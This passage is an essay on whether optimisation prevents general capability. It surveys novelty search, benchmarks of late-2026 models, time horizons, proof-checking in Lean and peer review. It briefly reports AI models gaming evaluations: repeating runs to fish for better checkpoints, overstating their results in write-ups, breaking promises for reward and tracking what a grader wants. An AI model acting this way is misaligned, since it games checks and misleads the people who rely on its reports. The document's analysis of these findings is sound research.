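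A consistent aim differs from general ability. This aim could also be harmful, since the late version often broke promises when it expected a reward for doing so. The size of the effect also varied between evaluations. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version, possibly because they drew attention to honesty.

### Search without a fixed objective

Some researchers have tried removing the fixed objective. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley ran the best-known experiments, published in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One method favoured robots that finished closest to the exit, while the other, *novelty search*, favoured robots that finished somewhere earlier robots had not. In a maze where dead ends came close to the exit, novelty search found a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs, and the objective-based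 method did so in 3.

The experiment shows that pursuing a poorly chosen objective can prevent a search from reaching it. Straight-line distance to the exit was a misleading score, because robots had to move away from the exit to get round the walls. But novelty search also selects for a high score, so it is also a form of optimisation. It makes outcomes more varied across the population of robots, but the successful robot may still be able to do nothing except get through that maze.

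*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examines whether the search method also affects a network's internal structure. It uses images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small neural network generates each picture. The visitors had no common target, and many found interesting images they had not been looking for.

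The paper compares a Picbreeder network that produces a picture of a skull with a network trained to produce the same picture by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Their outputs are effectively identical, but their internal organisation is very different. In the Picbreeder network, separate components correspond to features such as an opening mouth or a closing eye. The paper describes the trained network as "fractured" and "entangled", meaning that it represents related parts of the picture in scattered and overlapping ways.

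This experiment is closer to Flint's idea of retargetability than to outcome spread or achievable range, because a well-organised network can produce a sensible new picture after a small change. It doesn't measure the other two directly, since both networks draw one skull. If the result also held for large models, gradient descent could make them harder to adapt even when their outputs look perfect.

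The comparison has several weaknesses as evidence against optimisation in general:

- **More than one difference.** The Picbreeder network developed through a long series of human choices, and its structure could grow along the way. The other network had a fixed structure and one finished picture to copy. The presence of an objective is only one of the differences between them.
- **A narrow target.** A network that learns to draw one skull has no reason to represent a mouth as something that can open. Training on many skulls with different expressions might give it one.
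- **Scale.** Small networks that each draw one picture may be a poor guide to language models trained on billions of varied examples.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated part of the work with vision-language models choosing the pictures instead of human visitors. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one from gradient descent, but its components did not match features such as the mouth and eyes as neatly as the original network's did. This suggests that some of the benefit does not depend on human judgement. The vision-language models were themselves trained by gradient descent, so such training had not prevented them from guiding an open-ended search.

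### Adding options to the objective

Another approach, attainable utility preservation, gives an agent its usual reward but subtracts a penalty when an action changes how well the agent could pursue some other goal. The agent therefore has a reason to finish its task without closing off or greatly expanding its other options.

Early tests used small grid worlds in which each level had one possible side effect, which happened immediately. SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, is much harder. Cells in a large grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably, and an agent can disrupt a pattern just by walking near it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, said that attainable utility needed further research before it could work in environments of this size.

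*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reported that research about six months later, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, also includes it. The experiments compared an agent that pursued only the game's reward with one that also preserved its ability to pursue a single additional goal. That goal was randomly generated, so the designers did not have to list the side effects they wanted to prevent. The second agent still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead.

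The penalty is based on achievable range, which it measures by estimating how well the agent could pursue a goal it does not currently have. An agent that maximises the combined score is still an optimiser, but it loses points for giving up options. These experiments tested whether agents disturbed their surroundings, not whether they could perform a wide range of tasks, so they do not show that the penalty makes an agent more general.

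## What deployed AI systems show

The leading AI models of late 2026 are a direct test of the claim that optimisation excludes general capability, because developers produce them by optimising objectives and they work in many fields, whereas an agent in SafeLife plays only one game.

### One model in many fields

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model, released in September 2026, to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Pre-training adjusts a network to predict text better. Both pre-training and reinforcement learning raise a numerical score, so the model is clearly a product of optimisation.

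Its results cover several kinds of work. OpenAI published the figures for maths, security and computer use, and outside groups ran the other two tests.

| Field | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical physics | TheoPhysEval, unpublished research calculations | 49 of 50 |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard problems | 98% |
| Computer security | ExploitBench | 100% |
| Using a computer | OSWorld 2.0, tasks averaging about 40 minutes | 72.6% |
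| Unfamiliar games | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |

The physics test in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) consists of problems from specialists in 11 areas, including fluid flow, particle physics and gravity. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Astra could search the web and write programs but received no hints. It cost less than $3 per problem on average. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found errors in the experts' own solutions. They doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

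ARC-AGI-3 places a system in turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model has two scores from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the second preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. Constantin (2026) objected in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the higher score reflects the second harness.

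The setup clearly matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics but did badly at these games. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100%, again with the special setup.

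This dispute matters more for comparing models than for the question of generality. A model with a working memory is still one system, and a person who had to forget everything between moves except a few notes would also play worse.

### The version that fails and the version that survives

Astra is a broadly capable model produced by optimisation, so it is enough on its own to refute the claim that no product of optimisation can be broadly capable. The model does not have to be good at everything, because the claim is about breadth rather than perfection.

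Before training, a network has random parameters and can do none of the tasks in the table. Training therefore adds breadth, so even the weaker claim that optimisation always reduces a system's breadth is false. Later stages of training can still remove some of what earlier stages added, as happened in the pass@k experiments.

Astra's results do not refute the claim that a system with one fixed final goal cannot be broadly capable. Optimisation produced Astra, but that does not make Astra an optimiser, and nobody has shown that it pursues a single goal that stays the same whatever its users ask for. The results also do not establish what a perfect optimiser could do, because training does not produce perfect optimisers.

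Defenders of the original claim can therefore deny that the models are general, which would remove the counterexample, or deny that the models pursue goals, which would limit the claim to other kinds of system.

### Uneven ability

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, calls success on ARC-AGI impressive but not proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He expects GPT-6 Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where a program can check the answer. Several tests from the following months support that expectation.

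AI systems also fail at some very easy tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find straightforward, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

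Requiring several correct answers in a row lowers the score. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each of four independent questions right, it will get all four right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks. It is still good evidence that a model's success on its hardest tasks is a poor guide to its reliability on others. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found a much larger weakness in counting, where accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. Models with better overall scores were not better at every perceptual skill.

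Other failures are on tasks that few people could do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether models can invent a training method. The researchers chose a recent human-made method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen. They gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time to find a comparable method without internet access.

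Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. This fell to 15% when the researchers excluded gains from repeated runs and allowed for slower training. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which could raise their scores by chance, and exaggerated in their write-ups how new and useful their methods were. Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training but still did not match it, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

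AI systems get middling results on ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

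Judgement is a common weakness in these results. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Chandra and colleagues observed something similar in physics, though they could not measure it. In their experience, agents do not readily switch to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard, and the new problems agents suggest tend to dwell on uninteresting details.

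These results show that current models fall short of a skilled person in important ways, but not that optimisation is the reason. A model that solves 49 physics problems and miscounts coffee mugs has uneven abilities, but they still cover a wide range. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better on their task than models would have a year earlier. If optimisation caused the weaknesses, further training should tend to make them worse.

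### Long tasks and changing goals

The other reply, that a language model only produces text on request and so does not pursue goals at all, is hard to reconcile with how developers now use the models. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) recorded how long agents worked on complete physics research tasks. At its highest effort setting, Astra made an average of 194 tool calls per task, each a use of some outside program, and worked for 1.7 hours. One task in twenty took it more than five hours.

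METR measures long tasks by a *time horizon*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the 50% horizon as the time people need for software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR found that this horizon was doubling at roughly regular intervals. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to longer and more open-ended tasks.

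The exact time horizons are uncertain. Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons projected from benchmarks at an 80% success rate were 33 times the figure from data on work inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google.

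The shorter figures are probably a better guide to everyday work, but the reply about goals does not depend on which figures are right. An agent that tries an approach, sees it fail and tries another is steering towards a result. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can set itself a goal and correct its course. In Epoch's experiment, Fable 5 pursued a score by a method the researchers did not want, and described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

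These agents' goals change with each task. Astra works on a black hole in one session and a tax form in the next, just as the goal-conditioned agent in the five-ending example goes to whichever ending it is given. Defenders are therefore right that nobody has shown these systems to have one fixed final goal. The closest evidence comes from Højmark and colleagues, who found that more reinforcement learning made a model more sensitive to what it believed its grader wanted. This tendency does not establish that satisfying the grader was the model's only aim.

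### When a reply changes the definition

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work, and EconoTimes (2026) points out that the ARC-AGI-3 scores do not settle whether Astra meets it. One can reasonably hold that no current model meets either definition.

Defenders run into trouble if they first use "general" to mean "able to do many different tasks" and later use it to mean "at least as good as people at everything". Today's models may not be general in the second sense, but the argument about narrowing outcomes was meant to explain why optimisers are confined to a few tasks. It gives no reason why they would solve research problems in 11 areas of physics but fall just short of an employee's standard in graphic design.

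A new test does not by itself change the definition. ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice as models improved, but each version is meant to measure the remaining gap to the same definition. A definition has changed if a result that would have counted as success under the old wording no longer does. Another warning sign is a requirement that people also fail. A person might well slip at least once when answering hundreds of easy questions, and we would not conclude that they lacked general intelligence.

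*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) shows how a sceptic can avoid this problem. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use abilities in any domain, given enough time and information, and lists 23 candidate requirements, such as a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. He argues that larger models alone will not meet them all. The paper also makes five predictions, each with a named family of benchmarks and a result that would count against it, so a model's results could prove the view wrong.

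The claim that these systems are not goal-directed can change meaning in the same way. Current agents are goal-directed if the term means working persistently towards a result, but they may not be if it means having one permanent goal. Under the second definition, the argument covers only systems with one permanent goal. It does not rule out building broad systems by optimisation, which developers have already done.

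### Reed on practice and real-world data

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that optimisation will produce broad ability. AI companies have concentrated on coding and AI research, hoping that automated researchers will then quickly produce systems that excel at everything. Reed argues that automated researchers will not do this, because models become good at what they practise.

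The written record of coding is the work itself, but the record of most other work consists of descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning would not help if the relevant data do not exist. Simulation would not help much either, because without real results automated researchers could not tell whether they had improved at a skill, and because customers and voters reveal their preferences only by acting on them. An isolated system would improve its test scores without improving at the work those tests represent. Reed notes that software project maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automated graders accept on one well-known coding test.

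The weak results on judgement and the physics result both fit this account. Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems without web search, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that leading models have memorised much of the literature. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) similarly found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but thought the model unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. The ARC-AGI-3 score is harder to explain by practice alone because the games are meant to be new to the system, though training on other games may have helped.

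Reed's argument is about which tasks a company optimises for. It implies that companies could produce much broader systems by training them on results from the wider economy, so optimisation itself is not the obstacle. It also implies that doing so will be slow and expensive, and it is compatible with the breadth that models already have.

### Humans as a second case

Reed also remarks that evolution developed the human ability to learn by exposing it to varied problems. Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when they lead to more surviving descendants. This counts as optimisation in the broad sense, even without a designer or a plan, because it makes high-scoring outcomes more likely, with reproductive success as the score. It produced humans, who can practise law, compose music and study particle physics.

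Bakshi calls human intelligence the only instance available for study and describes it as partly a product of evolutionary history. If that is right, the one undisputed example of general intelligence came partly from a process of optimisation. This is a difficulty for anyone who rejects the evidence from AI on the grounds that only humans have general intelligence.

A defender could answer that selection has no fixed target, because the traits that help an organism survive change with its surroundings. Training on many tasks has no fixed target either, because the answer that earns reward changes with the problem. A better objection is that selection on genes only partly explains human abilities. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that people owe their distinctive abilities to knowledge accumulated over generations. But selection still had to produce brains that could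 learn from that knowledge.

Humans, like AI models, do not rule out the version of the claim that concerns systems with one final goal. People use contraception, adopt children and die for causes, so they do not treat reproductive success as their one final goal. Some critics, including Goldfeder and colleagues, deny that humans are general either. By that standard no known system is general, whether or not optimisation produced it, so the failure of AI models to qualify is not evidence about optimisation in particular.

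## How to judge such a proof without peer review

New arguments that optimisation excludes general capability often appear as preprints or forum posts, before any referee has read them. Readers can test most of them without specialist training by taking these steps in order:

1. Write out the theorem, including every "for all" and "there is".
2. Check that each term keeps one meaning.
3. Build the smallest example that satisfies the premises.
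4. Look for a counterexample.
5. Drop the assumptions one at a time.
6. Ask whether the proof would also rule out people or existing machines.
7. Separate the theorem from its interpretation.

The reconstructed narrowing proof, which uses exponential weights to show that optimisation concentrates outcomes, is a good test case because part of it is correct.

### Writing out the claim

Let H(p_b) be the entropy of the outcomes at optimisation strength b. With all its quantifiers, the proof's main result is:

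$$\forall X\;\;\forall u\;\;\forall\, b' > b \ge 0:\quad H(p_{b'}) < H(p_b)$$

X is any finite set of outcomes that are equally likely by default, and u is any objective that gives at least two of them different scores. This is true, but it covers one objective at a time and does not involve generality.

For a perfect optimiser whose objectives each have a single best outcome, the result implies that *for every objective there is one outcome that the optimiser always produces*. Concluding that the optimiser can do only one thing would require a proof that *there is one outcome that the optimiser produces for every objective*. The two statements differ in the order of "for every" and "there is". Similarly, the fact that every guest in a hotel has a room does not mean that they all share one. The theorem passes this check, but the conclusion about generality does not follow from it.

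The second step is easiest if the reader replaces each important word with its definition. The informal argument is that optimisation narrows a system's outcomes, and that a system with narrow outcomes has few options. With the definitions written in, it becomes:

- Optimisation lowers the entropy of the outcomes that a system produces for one objective.
- A system whose outcomes have low entropy for one objective can bring about few outcomes for any objective.

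The second sentence is now clearly a separate claim, and it is false of the commuter who goes straight home every evening. "Narrow" first described the spread of outcomes and now describes the range of achievable outcomes, so the argument fails this step. Its defenders can repair it by defining generality as outcome entropy. The terms then keep their meanings, but the comparison with people and machines becomes the difficult part.

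### Testing it on a lamp

Contradictory premises imply any conclusion, so it is worth checking that the premises of the narrowing theorem can all be true together. The smallest example that shows they can has two outcomes, such as a lamp being on or off. Suppose each is equally likely by default, and the objective gives 1 point for on and 0 for off. At b = ln 3, "on" has three times the weight of "off", so the lamp is on 75% of the time and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.81.

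An impossibility result also needs a check that each of its conditions can be met separately. If "general" meant succeeding at every conceivable task, no system would qualify, and "no optimiser is general" would be true for a reason unrelated to optimisation. The narrowing proof passes this check because the lamp at b = ln 3 meets its definition of an optimiser, and a lamp that is on or off at random meets its definition of generality as entropy.

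One change gives a counterexample. Before each trial, someone asks for the lamp to be on or off, and the objective gives 1 point for matching the request. The perfect optimiser is now a working light switch. Like the goal-conditioned agent in the five-ending example, it achieves every goal in its very small world. This refutes the claim that more optimisation means fewer achievable goals, but the theorem about entropy is still correct for each request.

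Readers who cannot think of a counterexample can use a computer to search for one. Without randomness, a world with three states and two actions has 3⁶ = 729 possible versions, because each of the six combinations of state and action can lead to any of the three states. A short program can test a claim on all of them. Finding no counterexample would rule out the simplest mistakes, but it would not prove the claim.

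A reader can find out which assumptions the proof needs by dropping them one at a time. If the agent's default behaviour isn't spread evenly over its options, stronger optimisation can raise entropy. This happens when someone who usually stays at home starts looking for a good evening out. The version of the argument about lost options fails if no act is irreversible, because the agent can go back.

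If an assumption makes no difference to a proof's conclusion, the proof may be about something other than the subject in its title. Several proofs from learning theory and computability would reach the same conclusion without assuming optimisation, but the narrowing proof would not. If b stays at 0, the entropy does not fall, so optimisation produces the effect.

### Comparing it with people and machines

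If generality means outcome entropy, skill makes a person or machine less general. A surgeon whose patients recover 99% of the time has an outcome entropy of 0.08 bits, while one whose patients recover half the time has 1 bit. A pocket calculator has zero entropy for any given sum, even though it can do more sums than anyone will ever enter. The repaired version of the argument fails here because it counts reliable people and machines as less general than unreliable ones.

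When a proof rules out something that exists, either a premise is false of that thing or the reasoning contains an error. The reader has to go back to the earlier steps to find out which. This test cannot refute a claim about systems nobody has observed, such as perfect optimisers with one permanent goal.

The last step is to write the theorem and its interpretation side by side. The theorem is that, with an even default and one objective, stronger optimisation of this exponential kind makes outcomes more predictable. The interpretation is that AI systems produced by optimisation cannot be generally capable. Someone who wants to get from one to the other has to add three claims:

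- Trained systems behave like the exponential formula. This may be roughly true in some cases, and researchers can measure it.
- Their objective always has the same best outcome. This is false of any system that responds to requests.
- Predictable outcomes indicate a lack of ability. This is false of the surgeon.

The theorem stands, but the interpretation does not.

### Kleinberg's theorem and its axioms

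A theorem can also pass every test of its logic and lose its importance when someone restates its axioms. The best-known example concerns clustering, the task of sorting items into groups according to the distances between them. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can have all three of these properties:

- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the clusters.
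- **Richness.** For every possible grouping, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency.** Shrinking the distances within clusters and stretching the distances between them does not change the clusters.

The contradiction takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a method has all three properties. By richness, the method puts every point in its own cluster for some set of distances, and puts all the points in one cluster for another set. If we multiply the second set by a large enough number, every distance in it exceeds every distance in the first. By scale invariance, the points still form one cluster. But we could also get these enlarged distances by stretching the first set, in which every distance is between clusters, so by consistency every point should still be in its own cluster.

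Any two of the properties are compatible. Joining towns less than 10 km apart satisfies richness and consistency, and always putting everything in one cluster satisfies scale invariance and consistency. With three or more points, joining those whose distance is at most half the greatest distance satisfies scale invariance and richness. An example in the online notes *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* shows how this kind of rule violates consistency. If three towns are all 1 km apart, the cut-off is half a kilometre and each town is a separate cluster. If two of them move to 2 km apart, the cut-off rises to 1 km and both join the third, even though the only change was a wider gap between two clusters.

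Margareta Ackerman and Shai Ben-David replied in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) by applying the ideas behind the axioms to a score that rates clusterings, instead of to a method that picks one. Consistency then means that a clustering's score must not fall when its clusters become tighter and further apart.

Suppose six houses stand along a road at 0, 1, 5, 6, 10 and 11 km, which suggests three pairs. If the last pair moves 1,000 km away, two groups seem more natural, the four nearby houses and the two distant ones. Kleinberg's axiom requires the grouping to stay as three pairs. Ackerman and Ben-David's version requires only that three pairs score at least as well as before, so two groups can now score better. They proved that their axioms are compatible by giving scores that satisfy all of them. Kleinberg's theorem is still correct, but it no longer gives much reason to think that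 good clustering is impossible.

In the narrowing proof, outcome entropy plays a similar role to Kleinberg's consistency axiom. It formalises the reasonable idea that a general system can do many different things. Restating that idea as variation between requests makes it compatible with perfect optimisation. The restatement answers the original theorem only if it preserves what made the axiom attractive, so a defender of the proof could reply by naming something important about generality that variation between requests leaves out.

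### What a proof checker certifies

Software can check the logic of a proof. In a *formal proof*, it checks every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is the most popular program among mathematicians for writing and checking such proofs, and its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

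Formal proofs used to be laborious. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic used AI to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own results. Someone with a new theorem about optimisation can therefore have its logic checked without waiting for a referee.

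According to Lean's reference manual, its check mark means that the kernel, the core program that checks proofs, has accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Because the author supplies the definitions, someone could define "Generality" as outcome entropy and formalise the narrowing theorem, and Lean would correctly accept that optimisation reduces Generality. Lean would also accept the same proof if "Generality" were renamed "Unpredictability", although the change would make a great difference to readers.

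Even a familiar theorem is easy to misstate. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. A misstatement that happened to be true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept its proof too.

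Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the one in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The code for one paper proves a corollary of its main result, a conjecture that had been open since 1960.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks whether the code compiles, whether the build includes the file with the main theorem, whether the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and whether it proves what its author claims. The axiom check matters because an author can assume a difficult step as an extra axiom or skip it with the placeholder "sorry".

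The checker can also have faults. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe a kernel error that let malicious code get a proof of any theorem accepted. Lean's developers fixed it in July 2026. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have the same error, which is a good reason to use several checkers. But using several is not a complete safeguard, because the person who found the error also showed that one proof could exploit both it and a separate fault in nanoda.

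### The Riemann hypothesis and an agreed statement

The most prominent test of this system came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

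Experts had already vetted the formal statement and included it in Mathlib, so nobody had to ask whether it had been designed to suit the proof. The volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was the same. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) and Rubinstein (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) ran their own checks and found that the proof used only the three standard axioms.

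The statement concerns the zeta function, ζ, whose zeros are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers:

$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}:\quad \zeta(s)=0,\;\; s \notin \{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\;\; s \ne 1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests a statement of the Riemann hypothesis by removing one clause at a time, and a reader can drop assumptions from a proof in much the same way. Without the clause excluding negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½.

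The first formal version of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean lacked the clause s ≠ 1. In ordinary mathematics ζ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere. If Lean's arbitrary value at 1 had been 0, the formal statement would have been trivially false. Two mathematicians pointed out the problem, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The value is about −0.98, so the versions with and without the clause are equivalent, but specialists had to check this even though the statement is only one line long.

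The proof was also certified well before it was understood. Rubinstein's working guide to it is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright, taking some of what it needs from the Lean code. This does not affect whether the theorem is true.

A Lean proof of a new theorem in a preprint is much harder to check than one of a well-known conjecture. Timothy Chow drew this distinction in reply to Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, which started a discussion of how to handle claims from outside the Lean community. Chow said that an average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean version of an arbitrary preprint theorem matches the original. Theorems about optimisation and generality have this problem because no library contains an agreed definition of generality.

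### Naturalized Orthogonality Collapse

*Naturalized Orthogonality Collapse (NOC)* shows how much can depend on definitions. It opposes the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a system's intelligence and final goals are independent. It accepts that a highly capable agent could in principle have any goal, but argues that in realistic conditions capable agents will come to preserve options and other agents. It also argues that an agent pursuing one goal at the expense of all options would be unstable, but does not claim that optimisers lose their generality.

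The author formalised parts of the argument in Lean and openly lists what remains unfinished.

| Part | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma A | An agent's updates drift towards greater capacity | Proved |
| Lemma C′ | Gains in capacity require gains in options | Proved for a 2 × 2 example; otherwise a conjecture |
| Lemma D | Agents come to value faster improvement | Main convergence proof unfinished |
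| Lemma E | In non-competitive settings, removing a partner cannot increase an agent's influence | Framework built; each model needs further proofs |
| Lemma E+ | A condition for when converting a rival is better than removing it | Algebra proved |

Lemma E is the centre of the argument, and it relies on the definition of "non-competitive". In a non-competitive setting, one agent's influence amounts to further processing of another's signal, and removing a partner is equivalent to adding noise. The lemma follows almost immediately from this definition and the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that further processing never adds information. It is harder to establish that people and AI systems are in this relationship, and NOC only hypothesises that such settings are typical.

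NOC includes a counterexample from competitive settings, which the author also formalised. If two radio transmitters share a frequency, each is noise to the other. When both signals and the background noise are equally strong, switching off one transmitter raises what the other can send from 0.29 to 0.5 bits per use of the channel. Lean can verify both the lemma and the counterexample, but deciding which better models humans and AI requires evidence about the world.

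Checking that terms keep one meaning also reveals a problem. NOC rejects mutual information as a measure of control, because someone who predicts a rainstorm perfectly has high mutual information with the weather but no influence on it. Yet the paper defines a system's "optionality" as the mutual information between states and actions. By that measure, a village gains options when its people start carrying umbrellas on the right days, even if they gain no other abilities.

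Writing out Lemma C′ reveals a gap between the formula and its interpretation:

$$\Delta\Sigma \;\ge\; c_1\,\Delta U - \lambda_\Xi\,\Xi_{\text{loss}}$$

ΔΣ is the change in options, ΔU is the gain in capacity, Ξ_loss measures the options destroyed, and the other two symbols are constants. NOC takes this to mean that capacity cannot keep growing unless options do, and that destroying options holds back future improvement. But suppose both constants are 1. An agent that gains 10 units of capacity and destroys 12 units of options satisfies the formula even if options fall by 2 overall. Destroying more options only loosens the formula's requirement. A complete Lean proof of Lemma C′ would therefore not establish NOC's conclusion.

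### What other kinds of review tell a reader

Journal referees judge whether a result is interesting and probably correct, but they rarely verify every line. A journal published the argument by van Rooij and colleagues that human-like AI is intractable, and Guerzhoy found that one of its symbols changes meaning within the proof. Authors can also send a rejected paper to another journal.

arXiv, the archive where many researchers post papers before publication, has moderators instead of referees. They check that a submission is on topic and resembles research. In October 2025, its computer science section began to require that survey and position papers pass peer review elsewhere first. An informal essay arguing that optimisers cannot be general would fall under this rule, while a paper with a new theorem on the subject would not, whether or not the theorem was correct.

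Conferences are also changing their rules. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, observes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, STOC limits each author to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. STOC also publishes the submissions with their authors' names, so a paper's presence on the public list shows only that someone submitted it.

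LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI risk, takes a stricter approach and rejects posts that rely heavily on language models. Under this rule, it automatically rejected one version of *Naturalized Orthogonality Collapse* (NOC) and *The Optionality Crisis*, an essay about keeping the future open whose author had used several AI systems for outlining and style. Its notice for another version of NOC gave two further reasons: insufficient quality for AI content and difficulty of evaluation. None of these notices identifies a false step. The rule saves moderators' time, but an author could comply with it by rewriting a flawed proof by hand. Applied to mathematics, the rule would also have excluded the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

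Forum comments can be faster and more specific than any of these. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo, also on the Riemann Hypothesis. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours. A lack of comments is little evidence that a proof is correct, because it may mean that nobody has read it.

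| Route | What approval tells a reader | What rejection or criticism tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | Specialists found the result interesting and saw no fatal error | There may be an error, or the result may not have interested the journal |
| STOC 2027 | Much the same, and an author can explain the work | Much the same; good papers also compete for limited places |
| arXiv | The paper is on topic and resembles research | It may be off topic, or of a type that needs review first |
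| LessWrong moderation | The post meets the forum's standards | The author may have relied on AI, whatever the merits of the argument |
| Forum comments | Little, unless the commenters worked through the proof | A great deal, if a comment identifies a false step that others can check |
| Lean | The formal conclusion follows from the formal premises | The proof has a gap, or there is a fault in the code |

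### Warning signs

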